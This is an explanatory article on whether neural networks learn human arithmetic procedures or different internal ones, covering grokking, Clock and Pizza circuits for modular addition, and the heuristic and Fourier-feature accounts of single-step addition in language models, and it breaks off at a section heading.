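# Whether neural networks learn the arithmetic rules humans define or different internal procedures

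## What would it mean for a network to add by a rule?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. A training process, not the designers, sets the weights by running the network on examples and gradually correcting it. Some networks learn arithmetic this way from sums alone, while large language models, the systems behind chatbots, learn it from text. People mostly learn it by practising a method that a teacher demonstrates. Whether a trained network arrives at the same method or a different one is a question about its internal workings, which the field of mechanistic interpretability investigates. Addition is a favourite test case in that field because everyone agrees on the right answers and the school method is easy to write down.

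### One function, several procedures

Column addition, the textbook procedure, adds numbers one column at a time from right to left. To add 36 and 59, a pupil first adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes 5, and carries the 1 to the next column. A carry occurs whenever a column's sum is ten or more. The pupil then adds 3, 5 and the carried 1 to get 9, so the answer is 95. The method works for numbers of any length, and the pupil needs only to remember the hundred sums of two single digits and repeat one step.

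A second way to add is to memorise the answers. Someone who had memorised every sum of two numbers from 0 to 99 would have a table of 10,000 entries, and could find 36+59 by looking in row 36, column 59, and reading off 95 without calculating. But the table doesn't include 136+59, and a table for all numbers up to 999 would need a million entries.

A third way to add combines a rough estimate with an exact last digit. For 36+59, rounding each number to the nearest multiple of five gives 35+60, or about 95. Separately, the last digits 6 and 9 produce a sum ending in 5. The answer is the number nearest the estimate that ends in 5, which is 95. For 37+59 the estimate is still 95, but the last digits give a 6, so the answer is 96. Rounding moves each number by at most 2, so the estimate is off by at most 4. Numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart, so only one can be that close.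 For two-digit numbers, this method needs no carrying and uses 441 rounded sums and 100 last-digit sums, far fewer than the 10,000 sums in a full table.

All three ways give the same answers to two-digit sums. They compute the same function, which pairs each input with its correct output, but they use different procedures, or steps, to get from input to output. Following the neuroscientist David Marr, cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction between the task a system solves and the algorithm it uses. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) applies Marr's distinction to AI, pointing out that a model can match people on the task and still rely on different representations and steps.

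### Why right answers do not settle the matter

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) uses this same sum to describe three ways Claude, the company's language model, might add. Claude might have memorised big addition tables, it might follow the longhand method from school, or it might do something else that also works on new sums. The researchers found a procedure of this third kind, in which Claude estimates the answer roughly and, in parallel, works out the last digit exactly. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) began with two possibilities, a robust algorithm and memorisation, and concluded that the language models they examined used neither.

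A stored table is the easiest of these to rule out. A researcher can leave some sums out of the training examples and test the network on them afterwards. A network that had only stored answers would have none for those sums. But this kind of test cannot distinguish the textbook procedure from a different procedure that is also always correct, because both give the same answers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, note that two models with identical behaviour may carry out radically different computations, one robust and the other a brittle shortcut.

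The brittle case is more worrying. Suppose someone uses the estimate method but rounds to the nearest ten. For 31+62, the estimate is 90 and the last digit is 3, which gives the correct answer, 93. For 42+29, the method gives 71, which is also correct. But for 36+58 it gives 104, because 104 is closer to the estimate of 100 than the correct answer, 94, is. A tester who tried only sums like the first two would conclude that this person always adds correctly.

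The tester can try every sum of two-digit numbers. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, charted the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Testing every case isn't feasible for longer numbers. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) note in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* that five-digit addition already has ten billion cases, and that the hardest are rare. For example, 55555+44445 requires a carry to travel through every column, which by their count happens in 0.002% of cases, so a thousand random sums would usually include no such case.

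Networks do learn rules that differ from addition only outside the range of their training examples. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) describes an experiment on binary addition in which training examples limited to ten symbols allowed a rule that matched addition on every training sum but differed from it beyond that limit. Some philosophers go further and doubt that any finite record of answers could determine which rule a calculator follows.

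A wrong answer may not show which procedure a network used. If a network answers 85 to 36+59, it may have dropped a carry, or it may have got the last digit right but misjudged the rough size of the sum. Telling these apart requires looking at what the network computes between the question and the answer.

### From "36+59=" to an answer

The language models in these studies are transformers, a network design that processes text in units called tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a symbol or a number. Llama3-8B, a model from Meta, has a single token for each whole number up to 1,000, so it receives "36+59=" as the four tokens "36", "+", "59" and "=". The small networks that Quirke and colleagues trained read one digit per token. The textbook procedure begins by lining up digits in columns, so a model with one token for 36 would have to recover the 3 and the 6 from that token before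 it could add by columns.

The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then adds to each vector in turn, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, compare it to the table in a jury room where a new panel of jurors arrives each morning, reads some of the notes there and adds its own.

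Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions. For each position, it computes a weight for each of the other available tokens and adds a weighted blend of their contents to that position's vector. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. It contains thousands of simple units, called MLP neurons, which each compute a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector and pass the result through a fixed curve that suppresses most low values. The output determines how strongly the neuron adds its own fixed pattern to the vector.

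The position that counts here is the equals sign, because the model predicts the next token from there. At the outset its vector records little more than "equals sign". Attention has to bring in 36, 59 and the plus sign, and MLP neurons have to turn that material into something that favours 95. Since each part only adds to the vector, the final state is a plain sum over the layers:

final vector = starting vector + Σ (attention output + MLP output)

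A last step converts this vector into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the model's top prediction. In a single-step answer, the model has only one pass through a fixed number of layers to compute the result. If it writes out intermediate steps first, each written token becomes input to the next pass, which gives the model more computation and a place to store partial results.

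The network's weights start out random. During training, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a program computes an error that is larger when the correct token gets less probability. The program then works out which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, makes those changes, and repeats this for each example. Nothing in this procedure refers to columns or carries. As Barez and colleagues write, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Any weights that make 95 likely after "36+59=" reduce the error, whatever steps the network uses to get there.

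Because language models are large and their training text is vast, much of the detailed work uses small networks and a simpler task, modular addition. Modular addition keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number p, much as the hours on a clock start again after 12. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) uses p = 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113. The complete table has only 12,769 entries, so a researcher can train a network on part of it and test every remaining pair.

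### Tools for finding a procedure

If a network added by columns, some of its internal activity would have to represent the carry, and the tens digit of its answer would have to depend on that activity. To test this, a researcher could run the network on 36+51, where the right-hand column produces no carry, and record the activity thought to represent the carry. The researcher could then run the network on 36+59 with the recorded activity put in place, and the answer should fall from 95 to 85. A network that looked up whole answers would have no carry to swap. A network that combined an estimate of the sum with a last digit would respond to a different swap. If it received the estimate from 36+21, about 55, while adding 36+59, it should answer 55.

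Researchers have to find the right parts of a network before they can run such an experiment, and they often start with a probe, a small model trained to read some quantity out of the network's internal activity. Nikankin and colleagues trained probes on Llama3-8B to pick the correct answer out of 1,000 possibilities, using the vector at a given layer and position. The probes succeeded only at the final position and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards, which suggests that the model assembles its answer there. A successful probe shows that information is present at some point in the network, but not that later layers use it. A sufficiently complex probe might also do the addition itself, because a vector that holds 36 and 59 side by side contains everything needed to work out 95. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend using simple probes, along with a control probe trained on random labels.

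Activation patching tests whether a network uses a particular component to produce its answer. The researcher replaces part of the network's activity on one input with the activity from another input and checks whether the answer changes. In Nikankin and colleagues' version, the model works on "226 – 68 =", whose answer is 158, while one component receives the activity it had on "21 + 17 =". If 158 becomes less likely and 38 more likely, the component influences the answer for those inputs. The test does not show what the component computes, or how it behaves once other components change too. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that an account of a mechanism can fit every measurement made at one site and still mispredict what happens when two sites change together. Such interactions can be small. In a well-studied language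 task in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, they altered one component and found that the effect of a later one shifted by a median of only 2.62% of its typical size.

Ablation, a blunter method, removes a component's contribution by setting it to zero or, as Quirke and colleagues do, by fixing it at its average over many inputs. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), zeroing can push a model so far from its normal states that the damage has little to do with the component's real role, which is a reason to prefer the average. If performance collapses after a careful ablation, the network depended on that component. If performance survives, the component may still have been in use, because others may have compensated for its loss. Queloz and Beckmann describe this in GPT-2 small, where backup components in later layers take over when researchers suppress one of the attention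 components that copy a name into the answer.

Researchers use many such measurements to identify a circuit, the subset of components that accounts for most of a model's performance on a task. To check theirs, Nikankin and colleagues fixed everything outside the circuit at its average activity. The circuit alone preserved 96% of the full model's performance on arithmetic, averaged over the four basic operations, though they tested only problems that the model already answered correctly. That is high, since Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. A good circuit shows which components contribute most and that they are nearly sufficient for the task. It does not show which procedure they carry out, or that no other components could do the same task. For example, Queloz and Beckmann cite twenty searches for a circuit behind a single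 task in GPT-2, which found several circuits with little overlap, each sufficient by itself.

So a circuit diagram shows where to look, but someone still has to work out what the parts compute and test that interpretation with swaps like the one for the carry. Researchers have done this for a fair number of networks that add. Their results bear first on the factual question of which procedure training produces. This leads to the philosophical question of what understanding a rule requires, and whether a network that reaches every correct sum by its own procedure understands the rule. There is also the engineering question of what makes machine mathematics reliable when the steps inside may be unlike any that a person would think to check.

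## What do small networks learn from modular addition?

Researchers know more about how networks add modulo a fixed number than about any other arithmetic a network has learned. This work began with a surprising training result in *Grokking*, where Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill the gaps in tables of arithmetic operations. In one run, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly every training example right in fewer than 1,000 steps, but it barely improved on the other half for 100,000 steps and took close to a million to become as accurate there. The researchers called this late improvement grokking.

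The delay depended on how much of the table the network was trained on. With a large share, accuracy on seen and unseen entries rose together. With a small share, the delay grew steeply as the share shrank. When a network was trained on around 25–30% of a table of ways to combine reorderings of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median delay by 40–50%. Weight decay, a training setting that steadily shrinks all of a network's weights towards zero, more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most other settings. For some operations, the network never generalised. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised the entries it was trained on, even when they made up 95% of the table.

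Later work showed that the delay is not specific to arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it with images, language and molecules, and eliminated it in networks trained on arithmetic tables. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression, which uses no neural network. The delay is therefore weak evidence about addition, and the procedure a network uses after the delay is more relevant here.

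### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied the inner workings of a transformer with one layer, four attention heads (copies of the attention mechanism that run side by side) and 512 MLP neurons. The network received two numbers from 0 to 112, followed by an equals sign, and had to output their sum modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got the training pairs right, and after about 10,000 passes through the data it also got the remaining pairs right.

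The procedure the networks learned treats numbers as positions on a circle, like a clock face with 113 marks instead of 12. The number 50 sits at 159.29° and 80 sits at 254.87°. Adding the angles gives 414.16°, which is one full turn plus 54.16°. The mark at 54.16° is 17, the remainder when 130 is divided by 113. A full turn is equivalent to subtracting 113, so the procedure needs no separate step to check whether the sum has reached 113.

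The network uses several such circles at once. On the circle with frequency k, the number a sits at the angle 2πka/p, where p is 113, so the numbers from 0 to 112 go round k times. Writing w for 2πk/p, the network first turns each number into the two coordinates of its point:

a → (cos wa, sin wa)

It then has to find the point for a + b, and two school identities give its coordinates:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

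sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

For 50 and 80 on the first circle, the top line is (−0.935 × −0.261) − (0.354 × −0.965) ≈ 0.586, which is the cosine of 54.16°.

The last step scores every possible answer c from 0 to 112. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as winding the clock back by c, starting from a + b. If c is correct, the hand returns to zero, where the cosine is at its maximum of 1. The score on one circle is therefore

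cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b)) sin(wc)

and the network adds up these scores over its circles.

One circle would be enough if the arithmetic were perfectly precise, but the margin is tiny. On the first circle 17 scores 1, while 16 and 18 each score 0.998. A higher frequency moves the problem elsewhere. With k = 14, adjacent marks on the circle hold numbers that differ by 8, so 18 drops to 0.71, but 9 and 25 now score 0.998. The close rivals differ from circle to circle, though, and this is why a sum over several circles works. Nanda and colleagues' network relied on the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on each, some candidates for 50 + 80 score as follows:

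| Candidate c | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

The highest-scoring wrong answers are 33 and its mirror image, 1. Using five circles instead of one increases the correct answer's margin over the best wrong answer from 0.002 to 2.4.

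### Evidence from the weights

Nanda and colleagues based this on the network's weights and internal activity, not just its answers. When they broke down the vectors for the 113 numbers into waves of different frequencies, only six frequencies had appreciable strength, and later parts of the network used five of them. The weights leading from the MLP neurons to the answer scores consisted almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each of the five frequencies, with less than 0.55% left over. The formulas cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) accounted for 93–98% of the variation in the neuron activity that fed these patterns.

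A close match could still be a by-product of some other computation, so the researchers also intervened on the network. A simple formula in one frequency described most of the activity of 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing those neurons' activity with the formula's values left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss, the error that training is meant to reduce, by only 3%. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output seriously harmed performance, while removing everything except those five cut the loss by 70%. Deleting only the ten patterns from the neuron activity made the network do worse than uniform guessing. Together these tests are unusually strong evidence, because they show both that the network depends on the rotation and that it gets almost nothing useful from anywhere else.

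The researchers also used the five frequencies to trace when the procedure formed during training. They computed a restricted loss, which keeps only those frequencies in the output, and an excluded loss, which removes them and measures the error on the training pairs. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. From then until about pass 9,400, the excluded loss rose, so the network was relying increasingly on the rotation, even for pairs it had already memorised. The restricted loss also began to fall. Accuracy on unseen pairs barely changed until after pass 9,400, when it jumped as weight decay removed the memorised answers.

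Judged by the test score alone, the learning looked sudden, but the new procedure had been developing inside the network for thousands of training passes. These measures work in hindsight, however. Nanda and colleagues needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they could not predict when the score would jump. Barez and colleagues describe such retrospective use as typical of progress measures.

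### Clock and Pizza

The identities above require the network to multiply a quantity from one input by a quantity from the other. MLP neurons are badly suited to this because they only add up their inputs before applying a nonlinear function. In these networks that function is usually the ReLU, which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Attention can multiply because it scales each token's content by a weight that depends on the tokens. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested what happens without this multiplication by training transformers on addition modulo 59, some with ordinary attention and some with attention fixed at the same value for every token.

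Both designs learned the task and placed the numbers on circles. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the first used the rotation procedure, which they named the Clock, and that the second used a different one, which they named the Pizza. The Pizza averages the two points instead of adding their angles, so the result falls inside the circle.

The average of two numbers' positions on a circle is informative because all pairs with the same sum modulo 113 have midpoints on the same line through the centre. In the earlier example, the midpoint between 50 and 80 on the first circle for 113 lies in the direction 207.08°, about two thirds of the way from the centre to the rim. The numbers 7 and 10 have the same sum modulo 113, which is 17, and their midpoint lies in exactly the opposite direction, at 27.08°, almost on the rim. Each answer has its own line, and the regions around the lines look like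 slices of pizza.

To give the two ends of a line the same answer, the network has to double the angle: 207.08° and 27.08° both double to 54.16°, once full turns are removed. It can do so approximately without multiplying anything, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two ReLU neurons are enough to make an absolute value. The resulting score is

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| × cos(w(a+b−c))

The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the Clock's score. The method is weak when the first factor is small. The numbers 37 and 93 also add up to 17, but they sit almost opposite each other on the first circle, so their midpoint is only 0.014 from the centre, where all the slices meet. Other circles make up for this. At frequency 14, the same two numbers are close together, and their midpoint is 0.98 from the centre.

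Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the procedures apart. They measured how independent the correct answer's score was of a − b, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their example Clock network scored 0.85 and their Pizza network 0.17. They also compared how the output responds to small changes in each number's vector. The responses should match if the network uses only the average of the two vectors. The match was 99% in the Pizza network and 33% in the Clock network. When the researchers deleted all but one of the Pizza network's circles, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed on exactly the differences a − b that the formula predicts. With three circles each, the Pizza network reached 91.4% accuracy and the Clock network 100%.

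Whether a network learned a Clock or a Pizza depended on its design. Zhong and colleagues added a setting that controls the mix of fixed and learned attention, and found a fairly sharp boundary between Pizzas at low levels of learned attention and Clocks at high levels. Wider networks needed more learned attention before Clocks appeared, which the researchers attributed to the greater power of the other layers in a wide network. Some networks near the boundary may use one method on some circles and the other on the rest.

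Two procedures may not cover all the networks in the same study. Among the transformers that reached perfect accuracy, only 34% of those with one layer had clean circles, compared with 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more tangled curve. Many of the networks without clean circles may still have used waves, because the test was strict and would reject a network that mixed two frequencies in one direction. Zhong and colleagues left the procedures these networks used for later study.

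### One procedure or several?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clocks and Pizzas are two ways of carrying out the same, more abstract procedure. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 91 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Based on the first remainder, the answer could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. Based on the second, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Mathematicians call each list a coset. Only 10 is on both lists, and because 91 is 7 × 13 and those two numbers have no factor in common, two such remainders always determine exactly one answer.

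This cannot work unchanged for 113, which is prime and has no smaller factors to divide by. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks instead use approximate cosets, which are sets of numbers that sit close together on one of the circles. At frequency 14, the numbers within two marks of 17 are 1, 9, 17, 25 and 33. At frequency 35, they are 17, 46, 59, 88 and 101. Only 17 is in both sets. Real neurons respond to a much wider stretch of the circle, so each circle rules out fewer numbers and a network needs more circles to narrow down the answer in the same way.

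The account yields a prediction about how many circles a network needs. If it picks m frequencies at random for addition modulo n, then with probability at least ρ the correct answer beats every other by more than a share δ of its own score, provided that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

For n = 113, a margin of one tenth and a 50% chance of success, this requires four frequencies. Squaring n to 12,769 only doubles the number, to eight. The number required is O(log n), meaning it grows no faster than a multiple of the logarithm of n. McCracken and colleagues counted the frequencies in trained networks of both of Zhong's designs and in plain MLPs, for prime and composite n, and logarithmic curves fitted the counts very well. The exception was a network with a single hidden layer and no trainable vectors for its inputs, which learned all of the roughly n/2 available frequencies.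 The researchers identified what triggers the switch from many frequencies to few, but could not explain why it happens.

Much of this disagreement is about the level of description rather than the facts. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any network has a trivial one-step description, from input straight to output, and that the choice of variables sets how abstract a description is. At the most abstract level, even column addition and rotation would count as the same procedure, since they compute the same function. A claim that two networks share a procedure is therefore informative only if it rules something out. McCracken and colleagues' claim does, because the number of frequencies could have grown in proportion to n but did not, and for n = 66, which is not prime, networks could have ignored the frequencies that give exact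 cosets but instead favoured them. However, the Clock and Pizza formulas also predict which pairs fail when only one circle is left. The approximate remainder account is too general to predict this, so finding where a particular network is fragile still requires the finer description.

Modular multiplication is a clearer example of a difference that came from how researchers described the network. Earlier researchers had reported that networks trained on it use all frequencies, without the sparse structure seen in addition. In *The Discrete-Log Clock*, Nguyen (2026) relabelled each number by its discrete logarithm, the power to which a fixed base must be raised to produce it, and found the Clock again. Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms, so the network was using rotations here too. Power and colleagues had already noted that, for a network that sees only arbitrary symbols, multiplication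 modulo a prime p (excluding zero) and addition modulo p − 1 are the same table with different labels.

Part of the dispute over Clocks, however, is the factual question of whether networks learn them. A Clock should compute the angle of a + b by the end of attention, so the signals entering its MLP neurons should trace a circle, whereas a Pizza's should fill a disc. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined these signals in the Clock network published by Zhong and colleagues and found a disc. They then trained 703 networks of each design. By their measure, which records the pair of inputs that activates each neuron most strongly, networks with learned and fixed attention were nearly indistinguishable. They conclude that the Clock, though possible in theory, "does not occur naturally in practice."

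That goes a little further than their own data. In Zhong and colleagues' test of matching responses, the two designs overlapped but still differed markedly on average, and a few neurons in the networks with learned attention carried a term in a + b that the Pizza account leaves out. Most likely, attention sometimes starts the multiplication and the MLP layer does most of it. Nanda and colleagues' central result would still hold, since they found the rotated point in the activity after the MLP neurons' computation. But they had not explained how those neurons produce it, a gap that *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticizes.

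He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give an answer for a simpler network with two layers and no attention, trained on addition modulo 23. Each of its 512 neurons settled on one frequency and its own starting angle. Each neuron's contribution contains the right signal, cos(w(a+b−c)), plus other terms that depend on its starting angle. Because the starting angles are spread evenly round the circle, most of these other terms cancel when the contributions are added. In an idealised version with every frequency present, two false peaks remain, at twice each input. For 50 + 80 modulo 113, these would be at 100 and 47, each half as high as the true peak at 17.

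They also replaced the neurons' ReLU curve with others after training. With an absolute value or a square, the network still got every sum right. With a straight line or a cube, accuracy fell to about 4%, which is chance for 23 possible answers. This fits the Pizza account well, because the network needs a curve that treats positive and negative inputs partly alike, as an absolute value does. He and colleagues worked out most of their theory for squares, but *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a ReLU network built from such waves with random starting angles also gives the right sum, with a probability that approaches 1 as the network grows wider.

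### What a finished table leaves open

This kind of network is exact on its own domain. Nanda and colleagues report an average loss of 0.00000024 on the about 8,900 pairs that the network had not seen in training. A single wrong answer would have raised that average to at least 0.00007, so the network answered every pair correctly. It learned to do this from about 3,800 examples, using a method that schools do not teach for addition. This result is a counterexample to the claim that networks can only memorise arithmetic, and to the claim that a network that generalises correctly must have found the textbook procedure.

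But the network has symbols only for the numbers 0 to 112, so it cannot be tested on longer numbers the way column addition can. Its procedure also does not automatically extend to sums of more numbers. According to *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025), the output of a ReLU network has to change slope more often as the list of numbers gets longer. A network whose neurons compute sine waves needs only two neurons to be correct for lists of every length.

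The networks also had no chance to learn the textbook procedure of carrying between digits, because each number was a single arbitrary symbol. Their use of rotation is therefore no evidence that a network which did see digits would avoid carrying. Modular addition itself favours a circle because its numbers wrap round, unlike those in ordinary addition. *Intrinsic Task Symmetry Drives Generalization in Algorithmic Tasks* (2026) argues that a network must arrange the numbers in a closed loop if it has properly learned that order and grouping make no difference to a modular sum.

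Even when a problem wraps around, a network trained on broader data may solve it differently from a small network. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) examined how Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about hours, days and months. A small network could learn the twelve-month table as a single rotation, but the language model first computes the ordinary sum, using the same mechanism it uses for plain addition, and then converts the result to a month.

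## How do language models add in a single step?

Language models learn from ordinary text, where numbers appear as prices, dates and page numbers, and many can add two numbers without writing out intermediate steps. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) tested three mid-sized models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B got 98.0% right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. Each model represents every number in these sums, including the answer, as a single token, so it must compute the whole answer in one pass through its layers.

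Some researchers who studied how language models add in a single forward pass found a large collection of neurons that each respond to a simple numerical pattern, with no overall method. Others found that the models arrange numbers on circles, as small networks trained on modular addition do, and use them in an orderly calculation. A language model has a procedure for addition in the usual sense only if the second description is right, and that procedure differs from the textbook one.

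### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. Their circuit for Llama3-8B preserves 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. In this circuit, the first MLP layer processes the two numbers and the operator at their own positions. A few attention heads then each copy information from one position to the equals sign, where MLP neurons produce the answer from layer 16 onwards.

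Few of those neurons matter. When the researchers kept only the 200 most important neurons in each of these layers, about 1.5% of the total, and fixed the rest at their average activity, the model still got its sums right. The important neurons also depend on the operation. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for addition are not important for subtraction, multiplication or division.

Nikankin and colleagues plotted each neuron's activity for every pair of numbers to find out what it does. Many of the plots showed a pattern that a person could name. One neuron in layer 24, for example, is highly active for 226 − 68 because the result lies between 150 and 180, and its output raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to a remainder, a pattern of digits or two equal numbers. Some respond to only one of the numbers, for instance when the first is even, and pass information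 to later layers instead of raising the scores of particular answers. The researchers call these patterns heuristics, and the collection a bag of heuristics.

A simplified case shows how such imprecise neurons can produce an exact answer. Suppose one neuron adds a point to every result from 150 to 180, a second adds a point to every result from 140 to 165, and a third adds a point to every result ending in 8. No single neuron identifies the correct answer, 158, but it gets three points, while other numbers, such as 148, 159 and 168, get at most two. The real model adds up the effects of hundreds of neurons, which vary in strength.

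An automatic test sorted the neurons into types, each based on a heuristic. A neuron matched a type if the problems that most strongly activated it overlapped enough with the problems that fitted the heuristic. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation, 91% matched at least one type. This figure depends on types that the researchers drew up after looking at the plots, as they acknowledge. It also does not show that the model uses the neurons in this way.

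Two ablation experiments address that point. In the first, the researchers silenced all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fitted the heuristic fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95%, more than on other problems. A complete collapse would not be expected, because several types support each answer. In the second, the researchers used the two numbers and the correct result to predict which neurons a problem would depend on. Silencing those neurons did far more damage than silencing the same number of heuristic neurons chosen at random from types that did not fit the problem. In Pythia-6.9B, silencing 25 of the predicted neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. The second experiment is the stronger evidence because it tested predictions made in advance from the categories.

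The same neurons also help explain why the model makes mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average, so the model did not lack heuristics for them. But together those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support. Some fail to respond to problems that fit their pattern, and others add little support for the correct token. The difference was small, so it explains the errors only in part.

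### Numbers on circles

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, looked for patterns in what whole layers do. They trained OpenAI's GPT-2-XL further on sums of numbers up to 260, until it got 99.74% of unseen sums right. They then applied the model's last step, which converts vectors into token scores, to the vectors at earlier layers. Between layers 20 and 30, the top-scoring number was usually wrong but often within 10 of the answer, and later layers refined it.

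When the model computed 15 + 93, the MLP in layer 33 favoured even numbers and the one in layer 45 favoured numbers ending in 8. Most MLP layers also favoured numbers near the answer, 108. Each preference is a wave along the number line. The preference for even numbers repeats every 2 numbers, the preference for a last digit repeats every 10, and the preference for numbers near 108 is part of a very long wave. Zhou and colleagues found that the strongest short waves had periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, and that five waves were enough to pick out 108.

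A wave of period T is equivalent to a circle on which the numbers come back to the same place every T steps. Researchers call a representation of this kind a Fourier feature. The calculation is the one that small networks use for modular addition, with periods suited to decimal numbers. For 36 + 59, a circle of period T gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(2π(c − 95)/T). With equal weight on periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the scores are:

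| Candidate c | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |
| 94 or 96 | −1.00 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
| 90 or 100 | −1.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.95 | −0.05 |
| 85 or 105 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 195 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 |

The smaller circles clearly separate 95 from 94 and 96. But 85 and 105 have the same last digit as 95, so only the largest circle separates them from it, and by a small margin. No circle separates 95 from 195, so the model needs some measure of overall size to tell them apart.

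A model that adds this way should therefore tend to be wrong by multiples of ten, and Zhou and colleagues found that many models are. Multiples of ten made up 93% of GPT-J's errors, 73% of Phi-2's (a small Microsoft model), and all of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's. This is weak evidence by itself, because a pupil who forgets to carry into the tens column is also wrong by exactly ten.

The researchers got better evidence by filtering waves out of GPT-2-XL. When they removed the long waves from the MLP layers, accuracy fell to 35.9%. The model still got the last digit right but missed by 10, 50 or 100. When they removed the short waves from the attention layers, accuracy fell to 78.4% and the errors were smaller than 6. The model therefore computes the rough size of the sum and its last digit partly separately, like someone who adds by combining an estimate with a last digit.

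GPT-2-XL acquired its circles from training on text, before it was trained on addition. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same design on addition alone, it developed no such short waves. It got 94.4% of sums right, and its errors were often off by one. The much smaller GPT-2-small got only 54% right when trained this way, but 100% when given number vectors from a model trained on text.

Most of this evidence comes from a model with special training in addition. Kantamneni and Tegmark examined models without it. They found that the vector for a number a is close to a fixed combination of nine quantities:

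a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity grows steadily with the number, and the other eight give the number's positions on four circles. A point that moves around a circle and steadily along a line traces a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, so this representation is called a helix with several circles.

Researchers tested whether GPT-J uses the helix by giving it a sum with the wrong first number and replacing that number's vector with one built from the helix for the right number. This raised the correct answer's score by 7.21. Inserting the model's own full vector for the right number raised it by 8.34, and the best general-purpose summary with nine quantities raised it by 6.13. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect. The helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5,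 so it does not capture everything the model represents about a number.

The rest of GPT-J's calculation follows in three stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. MLP layers 14 to 18 build a helix for a + b there, and layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for tokens. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this procedure as the Clock, in which a network adds angles. But they could not isolate how the MLP neurons turn two helices into one, the step that distinguishes the Clock from the alternative procedure, the Pizza. Their evidence supports the view that the input and output are represented as circles, but it does not establish which of the two procedures connects them.

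### Digits inside a single token

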